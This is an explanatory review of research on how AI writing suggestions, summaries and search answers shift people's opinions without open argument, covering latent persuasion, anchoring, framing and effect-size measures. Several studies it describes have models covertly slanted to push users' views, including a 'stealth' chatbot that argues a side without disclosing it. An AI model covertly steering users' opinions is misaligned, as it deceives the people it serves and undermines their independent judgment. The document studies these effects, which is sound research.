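# How AI suggestions and framings shift people's judgments without open persuasion

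## What influence without persuasion means and how it is measured

AI systems now complete sentences in emails, summarise articles, answer questions that people once typed into a search engine, and offer a first guess at a price or a risk. Any of these services can change what a user thinks, even when the system isn't arguing for anything. Psychologists have studied this kind of influence since the 1970s, and AI researchers have borrowed much of their vocabulary and several of their measures.

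Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) use the term latent persuasion for opinion change caused by an AI system that produces some views more often than others while it helps with a task. Their experiment, reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked people to reply to an online post about whether social media is good for society. Hidden instructions made a language model (a program that writes by predicting likely next words) favour one side. When the writer paused, the model suggested text to finish the sentence. A model favouring social media might suggest that people find old friends, then that isolated people find company, and continue with other benefits. Nobody told the writers what to think, and they could accept a suggestion with a keystroke or keep typing and argue the opposite.

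### Suggestion, stealth and open argument

Besides supplying a ready-made sentence, an AI system can shift a judgment without arguing for a view by giving the first number or answer. A user who asks what a used car is worth and reads $9,000 will probably haggle from that figure. A system can also narrow the options. If an assistant proposes four remedies for a town's traffic, the user may never think of a fifth that it left out.

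AI answers can also influence people through what they emphasize. In the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 American users asked their own ChatGPT accounts election questions just before the 2026 midterms. Two AI judges rated the answers and found outright recommendations in 2 of 576 replies to requests for voting advice. Yet answers that drew on a user's earlier conversations leaned slightly towards that user's party. The lean seemed to come from what the answers emphasized, since their sources and tone hardly differed.

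These routes overlap (a suggested sentence is also a first answer), but some are easier to spot than others. Jakesch and colleagues point out that a menu or a default setting is at least visible. Users, policymakers and even developers may not be able to see a slant in a language model's output, and it can arise by accident.

Overt persuasion is a conversation or message that openly argues for a position. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, describes persuasion as giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject. Current models do this very well. In the preregistered experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), they outperformed expert human persuaders. Such results serve here only as a point of comparison.

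Stealth persuasion falls between suggestion and open argument. An AI system is instructed to argue for a position and does not tell the user that it has one. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a chatbot that argued against each participant's prior view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The user still sees reasons and can reject them, but does not know that the chatbot has a side. Latent persuasion may involve no instruction at all, which makes "manipulation" an awkward word for it. Simon reserves that word for influence that works by deceiving people, and an autocomplete can lean one way because of its training data without anyone intending to deceive.

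### Anchoring and framing

Anchoring is the pull of a first number or answer on a later estimate, even when it carries no information. In the classic demonstration, described in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune, numbered from 0 to 100, in front of participants. They then asked whether quantities such as the percentage of African countries in the United Nations were higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and had participants give their own estimates. According to *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?* (Collins, 2025), the wheel was rigged to stop at 10 or 65. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

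The wheel matters to the design because a spin that looks random gives people no information about the United Nations. If a knowledgeable friend had suggested the number, it would have been sensible for them to move their estimates towards it.

People can also anchor on their own unfinished work. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. The median guess was 2,250 in the first group and 512 in the second, and the right answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation was that the students multiplied the first few numbers, which gives a much larger result in descending order, and then extrapolated too little.

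Framing means presenting the same matter with different wording, emphasis or selection, in a way that can change people's judgments. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked 152 students to imagine a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. Programme A would save 200 people, while programme B offered a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of these students, 72% chose A. Another 155 students read the same story with the outcomes described as deaths. Under programme C, 400 people would die, while under programme D there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% chose C. A and C are the same programme, since saving 200 of 600 people means losing the other 400, but changing "saved" to "die" lowered the share who chose it by 50 percentage points.

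Their explanation, prospect theory, starts from the idea that people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further unit counts for a little less than the one before. The square root can illustrate this. Saving 200 people for certain is then worth √200, or about 14.1, while the gamble is worth a third of √600, or about 8.2, so people prefer the certain option. When the same options are described as deaths, the certain loss counts as √400, or 20, and the gamble as two-thirds of √600, or about 16.3, so the gamble seems less bad.

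The effect also appears in newer samples, but it is smaller. In *Online panels in social science research*, 73.7% of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk chose the certain option under the "saved" wording and 41.0% chose it under the "die" wording, a gap of about 33 points. On another online panel, the figures were 63.7% and 37.1%, a gap of about 27 points.

It is less clear how far the disease problem applies to AI summaries. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) separates equivalency framing, where two descriptions are logically the same, from emphasis framing, where each description highlights different considerations. For example, government help for the poor can be described as a humanitarian act or as a matter of public spending, and neither description implies the other. A chatbot that stresses one side of an issue is nearly always using emphasis framing.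 A reader who changes her mind in response has not contradicted herself as the students collectively did, because she has been thinking about different facts. It is therefore harder to call her shift an error, even if somebody chose the emphasis to produce it.

### Units for a shift in judgment

For the wheel, the usual measure is the anchoring index. In the version that *An Experimental Study on Anchoring Effect of Consumers' Price Judgment* sets out, it is the gap between the two groups' median estimates divided by the gap between the two anchors:

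(45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20 / 55 ≈ 0.36

An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates ended up as far apart as the anchors. The wheel therefore had a little over a third of the largest effect one would normally expect.

This figure does not show which of the two numbers had the stronger effect, because that requires a comparison group that saw no anchor. *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* (Jacowitz and Kahneman, 1995) used such a group and set the anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of its guesses. Each anchor's index is the distance from the unanchored median to the anchored median, divided by the distance from the unanchored median to the anchor. If people who never saw the wheel had given a median guess of 35% (an invented figure), the low anchor would score (25 − 35) / (10 − 35) = 0.40 and the high one (45 − 35) / (65 − 35) = 0.33.

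Weight on advice applies the same idea to a single person, who answers once alone and once more after seeing the advice:

(final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Someone who first says 100, then reads an AI's estimate of 200 and settles on 140 has given the advice a weight of (140 − 100) / (200 − 100) = 0.4. Ignoring the advice gives 0 and adopting it fully gives 1. Some people fall outside that range because they move away from the advice or overshoot it, and researchers must decide how to handle these cases. *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases*, which scores each person's anchoring with nearly the same ratio, drops them, which removes 12.57% of all observations. The weight also doesn't measure accuracy. The person in this example should have moved all the way to 200 if that was the true value, and not at all if the true value was 100.

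When the answer is a choice between two categories, researchers instead count how often people switch. Participants in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* judged whether a set of twelve faces looked more sad or more happy, saw an AI's answer, and could then revise their own. They switched on about 33% of the trials where the AI disagreed with them and on 0.3% of those where it agreed. Because people almost never changed their minds unprompted, the 33% rate is informative about the AI's influence.

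Studies of opinion mostly report an effect size, d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the answers are. Jakesch and colleagues scored the opinions in participants' posts from −1 to 1. Posts written with the slanted assistant differed from unassisted ones by 0.29 on average, and the standard deviation was 0.58, so d was 0.5.

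If answers follow a bell curve, a d of 0.2 puts the average treated person above about 58% of the control group, compared with 50% if there were no effect. A d of 0.5 puts her above 69%. In *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, Schley and Weingarten pooled 2,601 results and estimated the effect of anchoring at 0.825 on a measure closely related to d, which puts the average treated person above about 80% of the control group. The same data offer some evidence that the effect shrinks or disappears when a number is merely present and nobody compares it with the quantity in question.

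Because d divides the shift by the spread of answers, a larger d doesn't always mean that people's answers moved further. A shift of 5 points on a 100-point scale gives a d of 0.2 if the answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, and a d of 0.5 if the standard deviation is 10.

Percentage points avoid that problem but create others, partly because the term is used for two different measures. One is a change in the share of people who give some answer. In the survey after the co-writing task, 35% of the control group and 45% of those with the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, a gap of 10 points (and a d of 0.22). *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) instead uses points on a scale of agreement, where an average shift of 10 points could mean that everybody moved a little or that a few people moved a lot. Reporting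 differences as relative percentages adds to the confusion. In the same study, a conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o shifted attitudes by 2.94 points more than a static AI-written message did, which is also a 41% larger shift.

An effect in standard deviations (d) does not convert to percentage points at a fixed rate. Kalla found that one openly persuasive conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, and gives the equivalent as 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no policy question. If attitudes followed a bell curve and the question divided it at the middle, the same shift would equal only about 14 points. Presumably many people were close to the dividing line, or the question measured something that the broader attitude measure did not.

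### Control groups and preregistration

All of these measures need a baseline. The unassisted writers in the co-writing experiment were already somewhat critical of social media, with 38% of their sentences calling it bad for society and 28% calling it good. Anyone who looked only at posts written with the critical assistant would have attributed views to the assistant's influence that people already held.

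A comparison with people who saw no hint can be hard to get. *Cognitive Biases of Consumers' Risk Perception of Foodborne Diseases in China* found that people could hardly estimate the prevalence of these diseases without a hint, so it used an official figure in place of a control group's median. Its index therefore reflects both the anchor's effect and people's ignorance of the official figure. Chatbots are hard to compare for another reason, which is that they word their answers differently each time. To account for this, the Algorithms+Elections Project asked every question twice with the memory feature on and twice with it off. The gap in slant between personalised and ordinary answers exceeded the gap between two ordinary answers by 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on a seven-point scale. This figure measures the slant of the text, not its effect on readers.

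Researchers preregister a study by publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis before they see the data. Without preregistration, they can try several analyses and report only the one that supports their hypothesis, perhaps without noticing. Collins raises this worry about a 2022 experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, which tested whether people with more time follow a wrong AI recommendation less often. Rastogi and colleagues report a single statistical test of that pattern, with a result that barely reaches significance, and don't explain their choice of method. Other reasonable methods might have given a different answer.

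### Three views of the evidence

Researchers who use the same measures disagree about what the results mean. Some think the influence is real but goes unnoticed. Mor Naaman of Cornell calls it "the subtlest of manipulations" in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The evidence for this view includes two preregistered co-writing experiments with 2,582 participants, which Williams-Ceci and colleagues report in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. Collins argues that following an AI is mostly a sound use of information, and that people more often underweight good advice than overweight it. Kalla concludes that the effect is very small in everyday use, because eight weeks with the stealthy chatbot moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point.

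## Writing assistants that change their users' opinions

The claim that AI suggestions change minds unnoticed comes mainly from a group of researchers around Mor Naaman at Cornell, including Maurice Jakesch and Sterling Williams-Ceci. They argue that people form a view on an issue partly by writing about it, and that an assistant can influence this process by suggesting words the writer can adopt as her own. She might be on her guard with an advert, but she has little reason to be here, because the suggestion looks like help with typing. Jakesch and colleagues compare a slanted assistant to a default setting, since it makes one view easier to express than another, much as a default makes one choice more convenient. One model can finish sentences for millions of people, and Science News warns that a shared slant could sway a whole population's position on a policy.

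### The social media experiment

For their co-writing experiment, Jakesch and colleagues recruited 1,506 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants had to write replies of at least five sentences on a page that looked like the discussion site Reddit. A control group of 507 wrote without suggestions, 508 saw suggestions that favoured social media, and 491 saw suggestions that criticised it.

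The suggestions came from GPT-3, then OpenAI's most powerful model. Whenever a writer paused for three quarters of a second, the software sent GPT-3 the text so far, preceded by a hidden instruction to explain why social media is good for society (or bad, in the other group). But when a writer argued firmly for the opposite side, GPT-3 continued the writer's argument. The researchers therefore had the software insert another instruction just before the writer's latest sentence, asking for one sentence that continued the essay on the chosen side. The writer saw only the suggestion, which appeared in grey, letter by letter. Raters who checked a sample judged that 86% of the complete sentences GPT-3 suggested took the intended side, compared with 62% of suggestions that finished a sentence the writer had already begun.

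A separate group of 500 people rated the finished posts. Based on their ratings, writers with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good for society, and writers with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. This corresponds to an effect size of d = 0.5 on the text.

Participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves and accepted only 11.5% whole from the model. In most of the remaining sentences, the writer typed some words and the model supplied the rest. About one person in four accepted no suggestions. The task was short and paid $1.50, and some people did accept whatever got them to the end of it, since one in ten let the model write more than three quarters of the post.

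The effect was also larger among people who wrote quickly. Among those who finished in under 160 seconds, opinions in the posts differed from the control group's by 0.38 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.29 for all writers. Among those who took four to six minutes, ample time for five sentences, the difference was still 0.20 (d = 0.34). Haste may therefore explain about a third of the overall effect on the text. This estimate is rough because participants chose their own pace, and the slow writers may have cared more about the subject.

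People can write a slanted post without changing their minds, so the survey after the task matters. In that survey, the critical assistant made answers more negative by d = 0.19, and the favourable assistant made them more positive by d = 0.22. Both effects are less than half the size of the effect on the text, so people evidently expressed views in their posts that they did not fully adopt. The shifts are still noticeable for a task that took about six minutes.

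Participants might have guessed what the researchers hoped to find and answered accordingly. When asked about the purpose of the study, about 14% mentioned the assistant's effect on opinions. If only those people adjusted their answers, roughly seven in ten of them would have had to switch to produce the 10-point gap in the share calling social media good for society, which seems unlikely. A wish to be consistent is harder to rule out. Somebody who has just written five sentences about cyberbullying may be reluctant to say a few minutes later that social media is good for society, even if she believes it.

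### What the writers noticed

Most participants did not notice the assistant's slant. Among those who already agreed with it, only 10% said its suggestions were unbalanced. Among those who disagreed, 30% said so, but more than half still called the suggestions balanced and reasonable. Jakesch and colleagues grouped participants by asking them afterwards what they had thought before using the assistant. The assistant had slightly influenced those recollections too, so the grouping is approximate.

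The evidence that people failed to notice the assistant's influence on them is weaker. Only about 20% of those who disagreed with the assistant, and 34% of those who agreed with it, said it had inspired or changed their argument. The researchers interpret this as lack of awareness. But group averages don't show how many people were influenced. A 10-point gap in the survey could arise because one person in ten changed their answer and the other nine did not, in which case most of the denials would be true, or because many people shifted a little without realising it.

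In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) asked 19 people to write with a similar slanted assistant, then replayed the session to them, pausing to ask what they had been thinking. One participant denied being influenced, citing the suggestions they had rejected. Another admitted drifting from a neutral position but was comfortable with that because they could always take a sentence back. Participants chose which suggestions to keep but had no control over what the assistant showed them.

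### Five more topics and a static list

In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci and colleagues tried to close several of these gaps. The team includes four of the five researchers from the social media experiment. Dolan (2026) describes both of their experiments in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In one experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. Some wrote unaided, and others received GPT-3.5 suggestions of about 24 words that favoured the tests. A further group wrote without autocomplete after reading a list of the AI's arguments. The survey afterwards mixed the question about testing with unrelated topics to disguise what the researchers wanted to know.

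On a five-point scale, people who wrote with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than the control group did. That is equivalent to nearly half of them moving one step, for instance from "neutral" to "somewhat in favour". The list of arguments had a weaker effect.

About 30% of the people with the assistant accepted none of its words, and Dolan reports that their attitudes shifted as well. These people selected themselves, so comparing them with the control group isn't a clean experiment, but the selection probably biases the result against finding a shift. In the social media experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted less from it. Those who refused every pro-testing suggestion were presumably more hostile to tests than average to begin with, and should have looked more hostile than the control group if the suggestions had done nothing. Williams-Ceci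 says only that exposure "may be enough" to shift attitudes.

In the other experiment, the researchers measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before the writing task, so they did not have to rely on participants' memories of their earlier views. Participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The suggestions, now from GPT-4, leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. Participants' attitudes shifted from their earlier positions towards the assistant's side, while the control group's did not. Most participants again found the suggestions reasonable and balanced, and warning them about the slant did not reduce the shift.

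The researchers took the final measurement soon after the writing, so even with the early baseline they could not tell how long the change lasts. This is probably the most serious gap in the evidence, particularly since an eight-week field experiment with a stealthy chatbot found a far smaller effect.

In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) at the University of Michigan compared writing a story with an AI to reading one. Some participants wrote about their own lives under a possible policy future while an AI finished their sentences. One experiment, with 1,007 participants, was about cuts to science funding, and another, with 894, was about a cyberattack on satellites. Control groups either read a ready-made story on the same issue or used the assistant to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

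On satellites, co-writing raised support for the policy by 0.54 standard deviations compared with reading and by 0.67 compared with the unrelated writing. On science funding, the figures were 0.16 and 0.10, and the second was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The researchers suspect that opinions about science funding were more settled, partly because the issue had received about 30 times as much news coverage in the preceding two years. The study does not replicate the Cornell work, because participants knew the general scenario in advance and the ready-made stories differed from the ones people wrote. But it suggests that an effect on one topic may not carry over to another. Social media may have been an easier topic on which to shift opinions, since the Cornell group chose it partly because few people have entrenched views on it.

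### New information, deference and self-inference

Jakesch and colleagues consider three ways suggestions might change opinions. The simplest is that people learn something new or are reminded of something they already knew. An interviewee in *Reactive Writers* said that misinformation and hate speech would not have come to mind without the assistant. Another had meant to focus on the positives but accepted one critical suggestion after another because they "weren't wrong".

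Bhat and colleagues also reanalysed 1,291 sessions from the social media experiment and found the same pattern on a larger scale. If a writer saw at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds that the topic appeared in the post were about four times as high, and the odds that the writer discussed it in their own words were 1.65 times as high. Part of this correlation must come from writers influencing the suggestions, because a writer who brings up addiction will get suggestions about addiction. The comparison between randomly assigned groups doesn't have that problem, and there too, people with the critical assistant gave more space to addiction, bullying and loneliness than people who wrote alone.

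Jakesch and colleagues doubt that information fully explains the change in opinion. They reason that if arguments had convinced people as they wrote, the posts should have become more slanted from sentence to sentence, but the slant was there from the start. They add that people who do not notice a bias are probably not consciously weighing its arguments. Neither point seems very strong. GPT-3 was already helping people finish their opening sentences, so these could be slanted before anyone had been convinced. And a reader can learn something true from a one-sided source without noticing that it is one-sided.

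The static list is better evidence, because reading the arguments had less effect than writing with the assistant. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, an earlier version of the same work, concludes that the added information doesn't fully explain the shift. But people can easily skim a list before writing, and inline suggestions are hard to ignore. In the social media experiment, suggestions were on screen for about 110 seconds of a roughly 250-second session. Bhat and colleagues simulated when suggestions would have appeared for the control group and got only 72 seconds, so people with the assistant seem to have spent at least 37 extra seconds reading. Co-writing may have had more effect than the list partly because people took in more of the arguments.

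People might also adopt the assistant's view out of deference, either because they take it for an expert or because they treat it as a partner they ought to go along with. Of the participants who agreed with the assistant, 84% called it knowledgeable, and only 15% of those it contradicted said it was not. One interviewee thought the polished vocabulary made the text sound like the work of somebody who had researched the subject, and after a few sentences began pressing the tab key without reading the suggestions to the end.

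Other results count against deference as the main cause. Participants' comments in the social media experiment gave no sign that they felt obliged to comply. In *The As-If Machine*, people with a low opinion of AI shifted about as much as people with a high one. If deference were the main cause, those with a high opinion should have shifted more. Two interviewees who disagreed with a suggestion also said it made them want to argue against it.

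The remaining explanation is that people infer their opinions from what they have written. According to self-perception theory, people without a firm view infer their attitudes from their own behaviour, much as an outsider would. Someone who has just written four sentences in favour of standardised tests therefore concludes that she must support them. Williams-Ceci mentions two related ideas to Dolan. In cognitive dissonance, a person is uncomfortable having written something she doesn't believe, so she adjusts her stated attitude to match. In biased scanning, writing for one side brings that side's points to mind, and the writer is still thinking of them when she answers the survey. Williams-Ceci did not design her experiments to distinguish between these explanations.

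Co-writing shifted opinions more than the static list did, which supports this family of explanations. Jakesch and colleagues' finding that the model strongly influenced people who often accepted its suggestions supports it too. But if these explanations are right, people who accept more text should change their attitudes more, and in *The As-If Machine* the correlation between the two was practically zero. It is also hard for them to explain why people who accepted nothing from Williams-Ceci's assistant still shifted.

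A defender of the self-inference explanation could reply that counting accepted words misses how suggestions affect what people write themselves. Writers in the social media experiment produced about two extra words of their own on a topic for every suggestion they saw about it. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that texts written after people saw an AI's answer resembled it in wording, structure, and the sentiment attached to each aspect of the subject. A person could therefore reject every suggestion, still write a slanted essay, and infer a slanted opinion from it. This reply is plausible, but it makes self-inference hard to separate from the effect of new information, because suggestions can only influence a writer's own sentences by first bringing something to her mind.

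Older research on essay-writing helps a little in explaining these shifts. *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a replication across several laboratories in which students who wrote in favour of a tuition increase were more likely to change their attitude than students who wrote a neutral essay. Having a choice about writing the essay made no difference. Dissonance theory and self-perception theory both predict that it should, the first because a person who had no choice has an excuse for what she wrote, and the second because an essay written to order reveals little about its writer. The result supports the general claim that writing for one side moves people towards it. It also fits biased scanning better than the other two theories, unless the students in the "choice" group never really felt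 free to refuse.

If the suggestions only bring certain points to mind, the shift in opinion should fade as other considerations return, perhaps within hours. If people have revised their idea of what they believe, it could last much longer. An opinion survey a few minutes after the writing task would show the same result in both cases.

### Assistants without a planted slant

All the Cornell experiments used a deliberate slant. Jakesch and colleagues say they chose a strong one to find out what language models could do to opinions. Naaman defends this choice in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*, saying that bias explicitly built into AI products has become "a very plausible scenario". That may be so, but the experiments don't show what happens to users' opinions when nobody has deliberately slanted the assistant.

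In *Unraveling Downstream Gender Bias from Large Language Models*, Wambsganss, Su and colleagues (2023) had 231 students write peer reviews in German and found no significant difference in gender bias between those with and without AI suggestions. In *Contaminated Collaboration*, Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) think this was probably because the suggestions had no measurable bias to pass on. They therefore told a model to steer men and women towards stereotypical careers, and asked 123 students to write a career plan for a fictional graduate whose biography varied only in name and pronouns.

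The researchers calculated the share of sentences in each essay that were about achievement or independence. Among students who wrote without AI, this share was 12 percentage points higher in essays about men than in essays about women. The gap was 24 points with the biased model and 3 points with a neutrally instructed one. Nearly all of the change with the biased model came from the essays about women. The students' text followed the biased model's slant, and the neutral model may even have reduced their own stereotyping. The experiment measured only what students wrote, so their beliefs about men and women may not have changed.

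The length of the suggestion probably matters as well. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), a study of single-word suggestions in story-writing, cites earlier evidence that longer suggestions have more influence on the opinions people express. The Cornell experiments used phrases and sentences, which are closer to what today's email assistants suggest than to the single words a phone keyboard offers.

Ordinary assistants have leanings of their own, although these are not always political in the usual sense. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs on political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then produced a version based on the writer's rating, notes or paragraph, which the writer could edit. Readers who did not know which version they were seeing rated the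 AI-assisted writers 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale and 7.8 points more confident.

Writers generally disliked the idea of seeming more extreme, yet they edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs. They preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases, most often because they thought it expressed their opinion better. This supports the Cornell group's point that people readily adopt text that differs from what they would have written.

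*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports a distortion in the other direction. When people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, the share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among those who relied heavily on a language model than among those who wrote alone. Perhaps models sharpen a clear opinion but hedge when given an open question. Both findings concern the text, and neither experiment shows that the writers held a different opinion afterwards.

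In the social media experiment, the effect on survey opinions was less than half the effect on the writing. If that ratio holds, a weak accidental slant would move each user very little, though it could still matter if every assistant leaned the same way. Röttger and colleagues found that their three models never produced significant distortions in opposite directions, so switching between them would not cancel the effect. But an assistant that makes each person sound more extreme pushes people on the left and right apart, and would leave the average opinion roughly unchanged.

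## Summaries, search answers and chatbot replies that carry a slant

In the writing experiments, people may have inferred an opinion from their own sentences. People who read an AI summary, or ask a chatbot what a law does, have not written an argument, so if slanted output still shifts their views, self-inference can't be the only explanation. People probably also encounter slanted AI text more often by reading than by writing with AI. *Soft Deception by Design* (Quan and Shen, 2026) cites a 2025 poll in which 58% of American adults said they refer to AI summaries when they search online.

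In most experiments on reading, the researchers told the model which side to favour. In others, they used models as released, so any slant came from training or from the material the model processed.

### When a summary changes the tone

A summary has to leave things out, and the omissions can change how the original sounds. Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, measured how often this happens when nobody asks for it. The team, at the University of California San Diego, had six language models summarise 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 interviews from the American broadcasters NPR and CNN. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled each original and each summary as positive, negative or neutral. The framing-change fraction is the share of summaries whose label differs from the original's:

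framing-change fraction = (summaries with a different label from their source) / (all summaries)

| Model | Amazon reviews | News interviews |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 16.0% | 24.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14.9% | 22.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.5% | 21.9% |
| Phi-3-mini | 34.5% | 26.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.8% | 45.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 26.5% | 41.9% |

The published overall rate, 26.42%, is the plain average of these twelve figures. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, gave 21.86% because it covered only four of the six models. Qwen and Gemma, added later, changed the tone of news interviews almost twice as often as the others. All six are much less capable than today's best assistants, whose rates could be quite different.

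Some of the measured change must be labelling error. When Alessa and colleagues checked GPT-4o-mini on 500 reviews, its labels matched the customers' star ratings 92% of the time. If it made independent mistakes on originals and summaries, about 15% of faithful summaries would appear to have changed tone (1 − 0.92² ≈ 0.15). Three of the six models showed roughly that rate of change on Amazon reviews. The true error is likely to be smaller, because an ambiguous review tends to produce an ambiguous summary and the mistakes are therefore probably not independent. Even so, labelling error makes the lower figures in the table hard to interpret.

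The four models for which Alessa and colleagues give a breakdown generally toned Amazon reviews down more than they made them sound better. The most common change was from positive to neutral, which happened in 6% to 7% of summaries from three of the models and in 21% of those from Phi-3-mini. Only about 4% of each model's summaries turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one. With news interviews, most changes were between negative and neutral, in both directions.

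A summary can also mislead by relying too much on one part of the text. Alessa and colleagues found that in 10.12% of cases, the summary resembled the opening third of its source noticeably more than the middle third. Such a summary could make a review that starts with praise and ends with a list of faults seem favourable.

One of the paper's peer reviewers objected that summarising always involves choosing what to emphasise, and that without human summaries for comparison nobody can tell whether these rates are high. Alessa and colleagues conceded that they could not say whether people would do better. They argued that people can't feasibly write summaries at this scale, so the relevant question is whether the models' biases are acceptable. That is a fair answer for a shop deciding whether to display AI summaries, but it leaves open whether AI has made the problem worse.

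### Would readers buy the product?

The same reviewer complained that the team had only assumed that a change of tone affects readers, so the team tested this. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either original reviews or AI summaries of products such as headsets, headlamps and radios. Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for the original reviews. They were also willing to pay 4.5% more.

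The summary readers were about 62% more likely to buy (84/52 ≈ 1.62). Both the paper and the university's article describe them as "32% more likely" to buy, but 32 is the difference in percentage points (84 − 52).

The reported test statistic implies roughly 660 purchase decisions, or nine or ten per person, but a standard test of this kind treats each decision as if it came from a different person. The difference is probably large enough to remain significant under a stricter analysis. A more serious limitation is that the researchers deliberately chose extreme examples, in which a model had turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one. Changes of this kind affected about 4% of Amazon summaries. If each of those raised purchases by the full 32 points, the average effect across all summaries would be about 1.3 points. The more common summaries that tone down praise would presumably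 reduce purchases.

This may also not be a framing effect. Both wordings of the disease problem were accurate, whereas a positive summary of a negative review misrepresents the review. Buyers who trusted the summary may have reasoned soundly from bad information. The test also didn't include faithful summaries, so part of the difference could come from reading a short, tidy text instead of a long, rambling review.

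### Hotel summaries on Tripadvisor

Quan and Shen, at Virginia Tech, studied the AI summaries that Tripadvisor shows its customers. They collected summaries for 905 hotels in 21 American cities, along with 96,630 guest reviews, and used the automatic tool VADER to score how positive each text was, from −1 to 1. The average summary scored 0.94 and the average review 0.71. The gap was wider for hotels with few reviews. It was also wider for poorly rated hotels, where it reached about 0.45, and it fell towards zero for hotels with five stars.

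Quan and Shen report an effect size (d) of 1.30 and call it very large. But this d divides the gap by how much the gap varies from one hotel to the next, so it can't be compared with the d of 0.2 for opinions in the co-writing experiments. Part of the gap may also come from the scoring tool, which adds up the positive and negative words in a text and compresses the total. As an invented example, suppose 85 out of 100 guests write reviews that score 0.95 and the other 15 write complaints that score −0.6. The average is 0.72. A faithful summary would contain mostly praise and a complaint or two, but it would still score close to 1 because it has so many positive words. The gap would also tend to be wider for hotels with more complaints, as Quan and Shen found.

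Even so, a traveller who reads only the summaries will find it harder to tell a mediocre hotel from a good one, because nearly all of them sound excellent. Quan and Shen measured the text and not its readers, so whether this changes what people book is unknown. Their result also conflicts with the Amazon study, where models mostly toned down praise. Tripadvisor condenses about a hundred opinions into one paragraph, while Alessa's models shortened one long review at a time, and the two teams measured tone differently. AI summaries evidently don't have one bias that holds for every product.

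### A one-sided answer above the search results

The best evidence about the effect on opinions comes from Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*. They showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had twelve results in random order: four described benefits, four described harms and four were neutral. Most pages also had a 100-word summary by GPT-4o, which had been instructed to mention only the benefits or only the harms. The summary appeared at the top or in the middle of the page. A control group of 396 people saw the results without a summary.

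Readers of the raw milk summary, for example, saw that raw milk may help people who are lactose intolerant and protect children from allergies. Every point in the summary came from the results further down the page, which the control group also saw. The groups also spent about the same time on the page. So the summary could only change opinions by selecting and repeating points from those results, which makes the experiment a clean test of emphasis framing.

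Attitudes moved towards the summary's side by d = 0.25 when it listed benefits and d = 0.27 when it listed harms, each just under 0.4 points on the six-point scale. These effects are slightly larger than those in the social media co-writing experiment, although readers only had to look at a page. The gap between the two slanted groups, about half a standard deviation, better shows how much influence a search company has when it decides which summary to show.

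On the other outcomes the results are weaker:

| Outcome | Benefits summary vs none | Harms summary vs none |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the product or practice | 0.25 | −0.27 |
| Intention to use or consume it | 0.09 (not significant) | −0.21 |
| Support for related policy | 0.04 (not significant) | −0.23 |

Xu and colleagues report that summaries influenced all three outcomes, but that result comes from testing the two kinds of summary together. On its own, a summary of benefits had no detectable effect on what people intended to do or on the policies they supported. The data don't establish that warnings are more powerful than recommendations, because the difference between their effects was not significant for any outcome. A simpler reading is that a short text can more easily change how favourably people rate raw milk than make them want to drink it.

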